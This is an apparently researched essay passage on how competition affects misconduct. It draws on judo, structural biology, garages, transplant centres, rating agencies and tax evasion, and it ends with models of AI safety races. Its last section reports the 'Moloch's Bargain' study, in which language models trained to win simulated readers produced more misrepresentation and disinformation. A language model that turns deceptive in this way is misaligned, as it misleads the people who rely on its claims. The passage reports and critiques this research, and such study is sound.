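It is less clear that fighters were responsible for all of it. The share with two or more penalties tripled, from 10% to 30%, even though the consequence of two penalties had not changed. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters committed their first foul sooner and then sometimes needed another. The average time to a fighter's first penalty did fall, from 139 to 107 seconds. But referees may also have become more willing to give a penalty when the first one had no consequence. The data include only the fouls that referees punished, so they cannot rule this out.

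Some of these fouls are also doubtful examples of sabotage. An illegal grip break stops an opponent from scoring, but referees give a passive fighter the same penalty.

Fighters received more penalties when they faced better opponents (a correlation of 0.15), and better fighters received slightly fewer (−0.04). These correlations are small, but they resemble Dutcher and colleagues' finding that weaker contestants lied more. Fighters were under pressure to beat a rival, but the prize for winning did not change. The judo data therefore suggest that contestants sabotage more when they have less to lose from it, but they are not evidence that more intense competition increases sabotage.

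Balafoutas and colleagues report that football teams played more defensively and committed more fouls after competitions increased the points for a win, citing Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005) and del Corral, Prieto-Rodriguez and Simmons (2010). This agrees with Harbring and Irlenbusch's laboratory finding that sabotage rises with the prize spread. The situations differ somewhat, because a player who fouls an opponent risks being sent off while the whole team shares the benefit.

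### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, asked whether this race makes them less careful. In their model, a project improves the longer a scientist works on it, but waiting increases the risk that someone else will publish first. Important projects attract more competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them most.

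Scientists are under pressure to be first, so their race is a tournament in which speed determines rank, though not a winner-take-all one. Hill and Stein found that projects in second place were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*.

Structural biology is unusual in having objective measures of quality. Scientists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that checks how well each model fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein combined three measures: how fine the detail is, how well the model predicts data the scientist set aside when building it, and how many of the protein's bond angles are implausible. The archive calculates or verifies these figures itself, so scientists cannot misreport them, and a low score means careless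 or hurried work rather than dishonesty.

Hill and Stein measured a project's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, based on facts known before anyone had solved the structure, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Using about 16,000 structures solved outside large public consortia, they compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. About 6% of the less important projects involved a race with another team, and the share was about 4 percentage points higher for the more important ones. Scientists finished the more important projects about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the resulting structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

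The estimated effect shrank by only about 10% when Hill and Stein controlled for each structure's size, which strongly predicts quality, so any extra difficulty in solving important proteins probably explains little of it. Comparing projects by the same lead scientist reduces the quality gap to about half a standard deviation. That is still large, so the gap probably doesn't arise only because careless scientists choose important topics. The difference in speed is no longer statistically significant in that comparison, so the evidence that scientists did worse work on important projects is stronger than the evidence that they finished them sooner.

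The consortia provide another test because they have less reason to care about being first. Governments fund them to map a wide range of proteins, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with over four-fifths for other scientists. If quality fell with importance only because important proteins are more difficult, it should fall as steeply in the consortia's work as in everyone else's. It fell less steeply, which supports competition as the cause. However, the consortia chose less studied and somewhat simpler proteins, so the two groups are not perfectly comparable.

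Hill and Stein then ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, varying how competitive a project seemed. The responses indicated that scientists work faster and run fewer quality checks when they think competition is strong. This makes it more likely that the pattern extends beyond structural biology, although answers to a survey may differ from what people do in a laboratory. (Tiokhin and Derex had earlier turned a similar trade-off into a laboratory game.)

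These results do not isolate the effect of having more rivals. An important protein brings a larger reward as well as more competitors, and scientists might hurry for the reward even if few others were working on that protein. There can also be good reasons to publish an imperfect structure early, as with the proteins of a new virus.

Hill and Stein estimate that later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but usually had to run a new experiment. Each structure costs about $120,000, so they put the total cost of these improvements since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions. The first teams could have avoided much of this cost by taking more time.

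### Two years of competition in Chilean schools

Prolonged competition might also change how people treat each other in general. The University of Würzburg's *Competition in the Classroom* (2025), a press release, describes research by Kosse, Rajan and Tincani on PACE, a Chilean programme. PACE guarantees a university place to the top 15% of pupils in each participating school, without the usual entrance exam. Unlike the probation rule in Chicago, it rewards pupils by rank. Performance over two school years determines who qualifies, so pupils compete with their own classmates for a prize that could change their lives.

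The study covered more than 5,000 pupils in 128 schools, half of which were chosen at random for the PACE programme. The researchers measured prosociality, meaning willingness to help and trust other people, partly by asking pupils how willing they were to help without expecting anything in return. They did not measure cheating. Pupils in the PACE schools became less prosocial, and the difference remained four years after the competition ended.

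The random draw makes this good evidence that PACE changed what pupils said about themselves. It is weaker evidence that competition was the cause, because the programme also changed who could go to university. Some of the difference four years later could come from pupils' experiences at university, or from the disappointment of those who narrowly missed a place. The press release does not give the size of the effect.

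If competition reduces concern for others over time, it could also increase cheating. In the earlier example based on Dato and colleagues' model, the guilt needed to keep the participant honest in the contest would rise from 56p to 63p if she came to value other people's gains at a tenth of her own instead of a fifth. Short experiments between strangers cannot detect such a gradual change, and the Chilean study did not test whether it leads to cheating.

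Kosse and colleagues suggest ranking disadvantaged pupils across a whole region, so that classmates are no longer each other's main rivals. They think competing together against other schools might even make pupils more cooperative. But Dannenberg and Khachatryan found much more cheating when groups competed with each other, so anyone who tries this should check the schools' marking as well as how well pupils get along.

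## Field evidence from firms and hospitals competing for customers

Firms compete for customers, who can leave for a rival, and some customers want the firm to break the rules for them. Studies of garages, transplant centres and rating agencies have found worse conduct where such customers have more choice. In these studies, more intense competition means more rivals nearby or a larger market share for a newcomer, rather than a larger prize spread.

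### Emissions tests in New York

New York State leaves vehicle emissions tests to private garages and fixes the price, which in the late 2000s was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Most of the garages also repair cars and earn far more from repairs than from tests. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, so garages had a good reason to pass cars that should have failed.

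In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests that 11,423 garages carried out from 2007 to 2010. On average, each garage had 1.6 others within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks). Comparing cars of the same make and model, and adjusting for age, mileage, neighbourhood and year, they found that a car's chance of passing was 0.089 percentage points higher for each extra garage within that distance.

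Only 7% of cars failed, so this difference means that one more rival was associated with a little over 1% fewer failures. The researchers estimate that at least 39,000 more cars would have failed over the four years if no garage had had a rival so close. They estimate that the extra pollution equaled that of a million average cars, assuming that each wrongly passed car pollutes about 20 times as much as an average one. The pollution estimate is probably too high, because by their own figures only the worst 1% of cars pollute that heavily.

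A higher pass rate could have honest causes, so the researchers looked for signs that mechanics were erasing the fault codes stored in a car's computer just before the test. After the codes are erased, several indicators show "not ready" until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two "not ready" indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so the trick worked better on the older cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones.

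This is the study's best evidence that garages were cheating, but it compares all older cars with all newer ones, not just those built around 2000. Older cars fail more often anyway, so any other difference between crowded and quiet areas would also show up mainly in them.

Rivals also made no clear difference to the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. That fits the idea that garages were lenient in order to keep customers who might otherwise leave.

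Another check uses fleet garages, which test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. If location mattered only through competition, their pass rate should stay about the same however many garages are nearby. The researchers report that fleet garages did not become more lenient when they had neighbours, but the study's estimates imply that their pass rate fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each garage nearby. Crowded areas therefore probably differ in some way besides competition, which makes this check weaker than it looks.

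The pass rate at new garages rose by 0.29 percentage points per rival, compared with 0.07 at established ones. New garages could not attract drivers with a low introductory price, and 40% of them closed within a year. Without close rivals, a new garage's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established garage's. The researchers conclude that newcomers led a "race to the bottom", but on these estimates newcomers were more lenient than established garages only where they had at least five close rivals, and only 6% of all garages had that many.

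Bennett and colleagues accept that their results are not definitive evidence of causation, because garages choose where to open. The results still match what Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts for a market with fixed prices and customers who benefit from misconduct.

### Patients in intensive care

Until March 2002, American patients in intensive care moved ahead of everyone else waiting for a liver in their area, and the transplant centre decided who needed intensive care. Several centres competed in Chicago. At one of them, the University of Illinois Medical Center, some patients listed as needing intensive care reportedly spent weekends at home. One was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. The university eventually paid a $2 million fine.

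In March 2002, the organisation that runs the liver transplant waiting list stopped giving patients priority for being in intensive care and began ranking them by a score based on three blood tests, which doctors can't easily manipulate. Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, compared transplants in the year before and the year after the change. He divided the country into the 50 areas within which centres had first claim on local livers. Twenty-three areas had one centre, and the others had between two and six.

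| Areas | Share of transplant patients in intensive care, before / after | Average severity score of those patients, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| One centre | 13.8% / 10.4% | 29.4 / 30.7 |
| Several centres | 26.8% / 14.1% | 26.0 / 31.3 |

A higher score means a sicker patient. Before the change, areas with several centres put about twice the share of their transplant patients in intensive care as areas with a single centre did, and their intensive care patients were less sick. Both differences largely disappeared afterwards. A fall in medical need is unlikely to explain the drop in intensive care use, because transplant patients were on average slightly sicker after the change.

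When Snyder controlled for other differences between areas, each additional centre was associated with a fall of three to five percentage points in the use of intensive care. The evidence on severity is weaker because the result is not statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

Snyder found no sign that the gaming sent livers to the wrong patients. Suppose an area has two centres, and each puts its three sickest patients in intensive care whether or not they need it. Those six patients move to the top of the list, where they would also be if both centres were honest. If only one centre did this, its patients would overtake sicker patients at the other. A centre that stayed honest while the other cheated would therefore harm its own patients, which is a more sympathetic reason for cheating than the garages had.

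If the gaming had diverted livers to healthier patients, the average transplant patient should have become noticeably sicker after the reform in areas with several centres. Snyder estimates that an extra centre could have raised the average severity score by at most 0.66 points, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.3% in expected one-year survival. Some patients may still have been treated unfairly without this showing in the average, and the unnecessary intensive care was expensive.

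Snyder also warns against attributing his results to competition, because he could not isolate what determined the number of centres in each area. The transplant centres are still a striking case because they are non-profits, bound by medical ethics, and few enough to know one another.

Snyder cites a similar finding for heart transplants. Scanlon and colleagues (2004) found that areas with more transplant centres gave more patients the most urgent status, until a 1999 reform made that status less subjective. The gaming may have continued after the reform. *Rationing through classification* cites later work by Parker and colleagues (2018), in which a statistical measure of overtreatment in heart patients rose strongly with the number of competing centres.

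### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate its risk of default. The company wants a high rating, but the investors who use the rating for free want an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated this business. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

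In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that more competition made ratings worse, although many politicians and regulators expected it to improve them. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could test whether the two older agencies' ratings changed more where Fitch grew faster.

Where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to the returns investors demanded on the bonds. S&P's ratings also predicted default less accurately. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was at the 25th percentile, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was at the 75th percentile, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

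Fitch did not enter industries at random, so Becker and Milbourn checked several other explanations:

- Fitch might have grown in industries that were booming and deserved better ratings. But its share was not related to industry profits or to demand for debt.
- Default might have been harder to predict where Fitch grew. But accounting ratios predicted default no worse in those industries.
- Fitch might have rated mainly the strongest companies. But the bonds it rated tended to have lower ratings from the other two agencies.

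These checks make competition the most likely cause of the decline. However, defaults are rare, so the fall from 7.7 to 2.2 is probably a rough estimate.

Becker and Milbourn's suggested explanation for the result is that concern for their reputations had kept the two agencies careful, and that competition weakened this concern. Investors learn slowly whether ratings are accurate, because a default may come years later. An agency that expects large profits for years has a good reason to protect its reputation, but less reason once a rival takes some of those profits. This argument resembles Thanassoulis's point about shrinking margins.

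Inflated ratings were not illegal, though, and the statistics cannot show whether analysts knew their ratings were too high. The study is therefore better evidence that competition lowered standards than that it increased deliberate cheating.

### Hidden profits in China

Garages and rating agencies bent the rules for their customers. A manufacturer that hides its profits from the tax authorities does it for itself, but it can spend the money it saves on advertising, discounts or research. In the model in the working paper *Does Competition Encourage Unethical Behavior?*, honest firms lose business to rivals that invest their unpaid tax, and they lose more in more competitive markets. Cai, Liu and Xiao reach much the same conclusion as Shleifer, but they do not assume that owners care less about ethics as they get poorer.

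They tested it on more than 20,000 large and medium-sized Chinese industrial firms, using data from 1995 to 2002. Because nobody outside a firm knew its true profit, the researchers estimated it by subtracting materials, interest, wages and depreciation from output, using figures that firms gave the national statistics office. This estimate can differ from true profit for innocent reasons, such as goods that a firm has made but not yet sold. The researchers therefore measured how much more profit firms reported when their estimated profit was higher, rather than treating the gap between estimated and reported profit as hidden profit.

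On average, a firm with an extra million yuan of estimated profit reported about 290,000 yuan more in profit. In an industry where the number of firms was one standard deviation above average, such a firm reported about 250,000 yuan more, a drop of 13%. With other measures of competition, the drop ranged from about 7% to 18%.

The method works only if competition does not change the legitimate differences between the two kinds of profit. For example, firms in crowded industries might sell less of what they make, which would look like hidden profit. Cai and colleagues found that changes in unsold stock and short-term debts had almost no relation to competition, and controlling for them barely changed the results.

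The 18% figure is less reliable than the others because it depends on low average profit margins being a sign of competition. If those margins are calculated from reported profits, an industry whose firms hide profits will look competitive even if it isn't.

The working paper also found that private and collectively owned firms reported 18.5% less profit than similar state-owned, foreign and mixed firms. The private and collective firms had weaker legal protection and little access to bank loans. This unequal treatment may have encouraged them to hide profit at least as much as competition did.

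Cai and Liu (2009) again found, in the later published study *Competition and Corporate Tax Avoidance*, that firms in more competitive environments avoided more tax. They used changes in government policy and other statistical methods to deal with the possibility that something else drove both competition and avoidance.

Research from other countries is less consistent. Pittman and Podolski (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Tax Avoidance*, found that when import competition was one standard deviation stronger, firms paid an effective tax rate 9% lower than the standard level. The association was strongest in groups including firms that were short of money, which fits the Chinese results. But *The relation between product market competition and corporate tax avoidance* found that South Korean firms avoided less tax when they faced stronger competition, especially if they had independent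 boards. The paper suggests that competition disciplines managers who might otherwise take risks with the company's taxes.

*Two Faces of Product Market Competition and Tax Avoidance* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) offers a model that could reconcile these findings. In the model, competition makes managers more afraid of punishment, which gives them more reason to avoid tax, but it also reduces the value of the savings to shareholders. Avoidance therefore rises with competition up to a point and then falls. A curve like this can fit almost any pair of conflicting results, so it would be more convincing if researchers predicted the turning point in advance. Much tax avoidance is legal, so a low tax rate alone doesn't show that a firm broke any rules.

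### The chief executive's job as a prize

Companies also run contests among their own managers. Lazear and Rosen argued that the chief executive's job is a prize for the deputies. If they are right, the gap between the chief executive's pay and the deputies' pay is the prize spread, and the laboratory experiments suggest there will be more cheating where that gap is larger.

Haß, Müller and Vergauwe (2015), in *Tournament Incentives and Corporate Fraud*, found that companies with larger pay gaps between the chief executive and other senior executives were more likely to commit fraud. An executive competing for the top job might inflate her division's results, or take risks that she then has to conceal.

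But a company could have both a large pay gap and more fraud without any contest between its deputies. A chief executive who dominates a weak board can obtain a huge salary and falsify the accounts without anyone objecting. Fraud can itself widen the gap, since inflated profits raise the chief executive's bonus. Researchers also know only about detected fraud. Large companies tend to pay their chief executives far more than their deputies, and if regulators and journalists watch those companies more closely, they will find more of the fraud there.

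Controlling for company size and the quality of the board helps, but nobody can measure everything that affects both pay and honesty. The timing of promotions would be a better test. Once a board has named the next chief executive, the deputies have much less to compete for. If competition for promotion causes fraud, the link between the pay gap and fraud should then weaken, and it should be weak in companies that always recruit their chief executives from outside. If weak boards are the cause instead, the link should be about as strong in both situations as it is elsewhere.

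Without such a test, the pay-gap study only weakly supports the claim that larger prizes cause cheating. It is still useful because it covers senior managers competing for large rewards, and few experiments can include either.

### When organisations break rules to compete

The garages, transplant centres and rating agencies all had customers or patients who gained from a false or generous result, while most of the harm fell on people outside the transaction. They also made judgements that outsiders relied on and could not easily check, as frontier developers do when they test their own models. The Chinese manufacturers differ in that the firm itself was the first to gain.

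| Organisation | Who gains | Who bears the harm | Why detection is difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions garage | The driver | People who breathe the exhaust | The garage carries out the test |
| Transplant centre (before 2002) | Its own patients | Patients at more honest centres, and whoever pays for the care | The centre judges who needs intensive care |
| Rating agency | The company issuing the bond | Investors | Defaults are rare and may come years later |
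| Chinese manufacturer | The firm | The public, through lost tax | Outsiders cannot observe true profits |

The New York evidence suggests that demanding customers and weak checks both matter, since competition made little difference for luxury cars or for cars that were harder to pass fraudulently.

Inspection can be weak even when inspectors visit often. New York's vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, at least one for each garage, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 that year. But inspectors cannot easily tell during a visit that a mechanic erased a fault code months earlier.

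Misconduct does not seem to require fixed prices, since car makers set their own. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that related cars' emissions on the road to the maker's market share and the number of similar models on sale. It found more cheating where competition was stronger. But a car can pollute more on the road than in the laboratory without a device designed to fool the test, so high emissions are not proof of fraud.

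Competition may improve conduct when customers are the victims of a violation or can easily find out about it, because they can go elsewhere. This could help explain why Chen and colleagues found fewer violations where competitive threats were greater. Bennett and colleagues also cite older research linking concentrated markets to corruption. Researchers chose to study garages and transplant lists partly because they suspected cheating there, so these cases cannot show how often competition corrupts firms in general.

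Bennett and colleagues suggest that governments should either inspect more closely where competition is strong or accept fewer firms and higher prices. The transplant reform instead left every centre in business and replaced the doctors' judgement with blood tests. Before the reform, each extra centre in an area was associated with a 4.7-percentage-point increase in the share of transplant patients who came from intensive care. Afterwards, the increase was 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

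## Models and experiments in which being first competes with being careful

A company racing to build a new technology can gain an advantage by skipping tests that take time, without lying to anyone as a garage does when it falsely certifies a dirty car. A lie in a die-roll contest costs a rival some money, whereas a dangerous technology might harm the rival, the public and the company that built it. Each company therefore has a selfish reason to be careful, but it considers only its own share of the damage. The structural biologists who rushed their work were in a mild version of such a race, because another team could usually redo a poor experiment.

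### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference to the outcome.

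A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, so the prize spread is e. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. Armstrong and his co-authors call e the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows its own capability or anyone else's. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, because the team's lower safety matters only if it wins. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

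s = μ/(en).

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1).

If all the capabilities are public, the best team's safety depends on its lead over the second-best team, Δ:

s = Δ/e.

Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

For example, suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, and μ is 1.5. The stronger team wins in every case, but its precautions vary widely.

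| What the teams know | Winner's safety, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Winner's safety, e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.75 | 25% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Their own capability | 0.60 | 40% | 0.80 | 20% |
| Both capabilities | 0.30 | 70% | 0.60 | 40% |

The last row shows why a close rival is dangerous. With e at 0.5 and a safety level of 0.6, the leader's score is 0.6. The weaker team could overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, which would be worth about 0.3 to that team. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 (a 60% chance of a working AI, worth 0.5 to the loser), so the weaker team has no reason to overtake. If the leader took any more care, the weaker team would do better by overtaking.

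### Rivals, hostility and information

Averaging over all the capabilities that two or five teams might have, again with μ at 1.5, the equations of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
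| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Reducing enmity never makes the race more dangerous, but adding teams usually does. Adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. For example, when the relative importance of capability (μ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

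More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Teams take more risks to compensate when they learn they are weak, and to stay ahead when they learn a rival is close. Whether it is worse to know everyone's capability or only one's own depends on the other conditions. The difference is small in the table, but with five teams, μ at 5 and e at 0.5, making capabilities public raises the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 22%.

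These percentages are useful only for comparing one set of assumptions with another, because nobody can measure a real company's capability and safety on the same scale. The model also assumes that the highest score always wins, and the result about information depends heavily on that assumption.

### When luck affects who wins

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model by letting the weaker of two states win by luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state i beats state j with probability

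exp(mkᵢ) / [exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ)].

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. If the states are equally careful and one has a capability lead of 0.3, the leader wins 65% of the time when m is 2 and more than 99% of the time when m is 20. Armstrong's version is the case in which m is infinite.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by more. When capabilities become public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information. They cite Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

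A model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), gives another reason to doubt that secrecy makes a race safer. Two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The effect of a large lead is also uncertain. It makes Armstrong's race safer, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a lagging state's willingness to use a risky technology depends on how capable it is and how hostile the competitors are. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in an earlier version of that model a larger gap reduces risk when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high.

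### When the danger makes care worthwhile

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which careless developers work faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

Suppose two teams compete for €600, which they share if they finish together. A careful team needs 12 weeks and a careless one needs eight. Ignoring smaller payments along the way, each team can expect the following income per week:

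| Chance of a setback if careless | Both careful | Both careless | Careless team with a careful rival | Careful team with a careless rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €25 | €30 | €60 | €0 |
| 60% | €25 | €15 | €30 | €0 |
| 90% | €25 | €3.75 | €7.50 | €0 |

At 60%, the teams are in the same prisoner's dilemma as the two athletes deciding whether to dope. At 20%, two careless teams earn more than two careful ones. At 90%, a team that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless earns more on average by being careful.

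If carelessness makes a team s times as fast, the dilemma exists when the chance of a setback lies between

1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

With s at 1.5, as in the example, that range is 33% to 78%. Han and colleagues conclude that a short race needs safety regulation only in this range, and that regulating below it would reduce welfare. They got the same result when the racers shared the damage from a setback. But they measure welfare by the developers' average income, which leaves out harm to the public. That harm could justify regulation even when every developer gains from being careless.

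The results differ for longer races, where income along the way matters more than the final prize. In the main example, with a 60% chance of a setback, careless developers dominate when the race is short, but careful ones do when it is long.

In some of the newer models, too, enough danger discourages racing. Low risk sustains perpetual racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while high risk rules it out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries could agree to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest, using a model in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If these models are right, whether developers race depends partly on how dangerous they believe it is, and one that underestimates the danger will race even when its own interests favour caution.

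### Guessing before someone else does

The models assume that people cut corners when doing so benefits them. Tiokhin and Derex (2019) tested this assumption in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*. Their paper is a registered report, meaning the journal approved the study plan before they collected the data.

They recruited 260 students at Arizona State University and showed them grids of 25 black tiles. The students had to guess whether more of the tiles hid yellow or blue, and could uncover one tile per second before guessing. Without competition, they played for 20 minutes, gaining 15 cents for each correct guess and losing 15 cents for each wrong one. With competition, each student played against the recorded guesses of an earlier student who had faced no rival. If the earlier student had guessed correctly and sooner, the new student's guess counted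 for nothing, as when another team publishes a scientist's discovery first.

Students facing competition uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid (95% interval 2.4 to 5.0), and their chance of guessing correctly fell by seven percentage points (3 to 11). In another version, they had to solve a sum before uncovering each tile, so they could also have beaten the rival by working faster. They still uncovered about three fewer tiles, with no sign that they solved the sums faster.

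This is good evidence that a race for priority can make people less careful. Guessing early was a sensible response to the rules, and Tiokhin and Derex found no sign that students in competition earned less per minute. In real science, much of the harm from wrong results would fall on other researchers who relied on them, but nobody relied on these guesses. The recorded rivals also could not react, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether two live competitors would make each other even less careful. A smaller weakness is that students entered the competition when an earlier student's record was available, rather than by a simple lottery.

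*Decisions from experience*, a related study with 277 participants, found an even larger drop. People drew about 14 samples before choosing when alone and about four when competing, which made their choices worse overall. According to the study, brief searches may still be efficient in a contest, since someone who keeps looking may lose the option to a rival.

### A human experiment framed as an AI race

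Nobody seems to have produced strong experimental evidence on how people behave in an AI safety race. The closest attempt is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online.

Participants played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. After the fifth round and each later round, the race had a 20% chance of ending. The player who was ahead at the end won £2, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

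| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people did not act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% condition after seeing how the first participants behaved, so they did not assign people to all three conditions at random. In that condition, 69% of participants were from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the others. After allowing for nationality and other characteristics, the level of maximum risk had no significant effect on choices from the second round onwards.

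The paper's title comes from exploratory analyses. In one, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it. But in the preregistered form of analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the estimated response to the rival was smaller and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was significant only when the analysis included their first-round choice (p = 0.048). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

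The payments alone would explain much of the risk-taking. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also chooses Safe every time shares the prize and earns £1.18. A player who chooses Unsafe once takes a 10% risk of a setback to win the whole prize, and earns about £1.99 on average.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. A setback also harmed only the winner, whereas the main worry about an AI race is that one company's carelessness could harm everyone else. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits. A better test would compare people racing a rival with people who could earn the same money alone, and would have setbacks reduce bystanders' pay.

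### Language models trained to win an audience

Competition can reward bad conduct even if no competitor decides to behave badly. In *Competition for priority and the cultural evolution of research strategies*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan simulated scientists racing to publish. Those who collected large samples often lost the race, so smaller samples spread through the population. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a similar kind of selection in language models. Their experiment concerns the effects of training on a model, not developers' choices under pressure.

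El and Zou used two small, publicly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers, all run by a third model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most readers preferred. In a method they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They used another model to check the messages for false or harmful content.

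The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain in wins | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
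| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also became more common, so nine of the ten combinations of model and problem got worse. This happened even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

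The paper's summary reports these changes as relative increases, which makes them sound larger. For example, the 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% increased misrepresentation by 5.7%.

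Some of the changes could be due to chance. Qwen misrepresented the product in about four more sales pitches across 1,024 test products. Its disinformation on social media rose from about 17 posts to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

It is less clear that learning to win caused the deterioration. Qwen barely improved at sales but misrepresented products more often, and Llama won more readers on social media while producing less disinformation. Further training of any kind might also make a small model less accurate. Training it on randomly chosen messages instead of winning ones would help distinguish between these explanations.

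The simulated readers seem to have been a reasonable guide to human tastes in the one case El and Zou checked. People compared sales pitches that Llama wrote before and after training, and preferred the later version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). A company that trained a model this way could therefore gain customers while making more false claims, without anyone deciding to deceive those customers.

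## What frontier AI developers have done under competitive pressure

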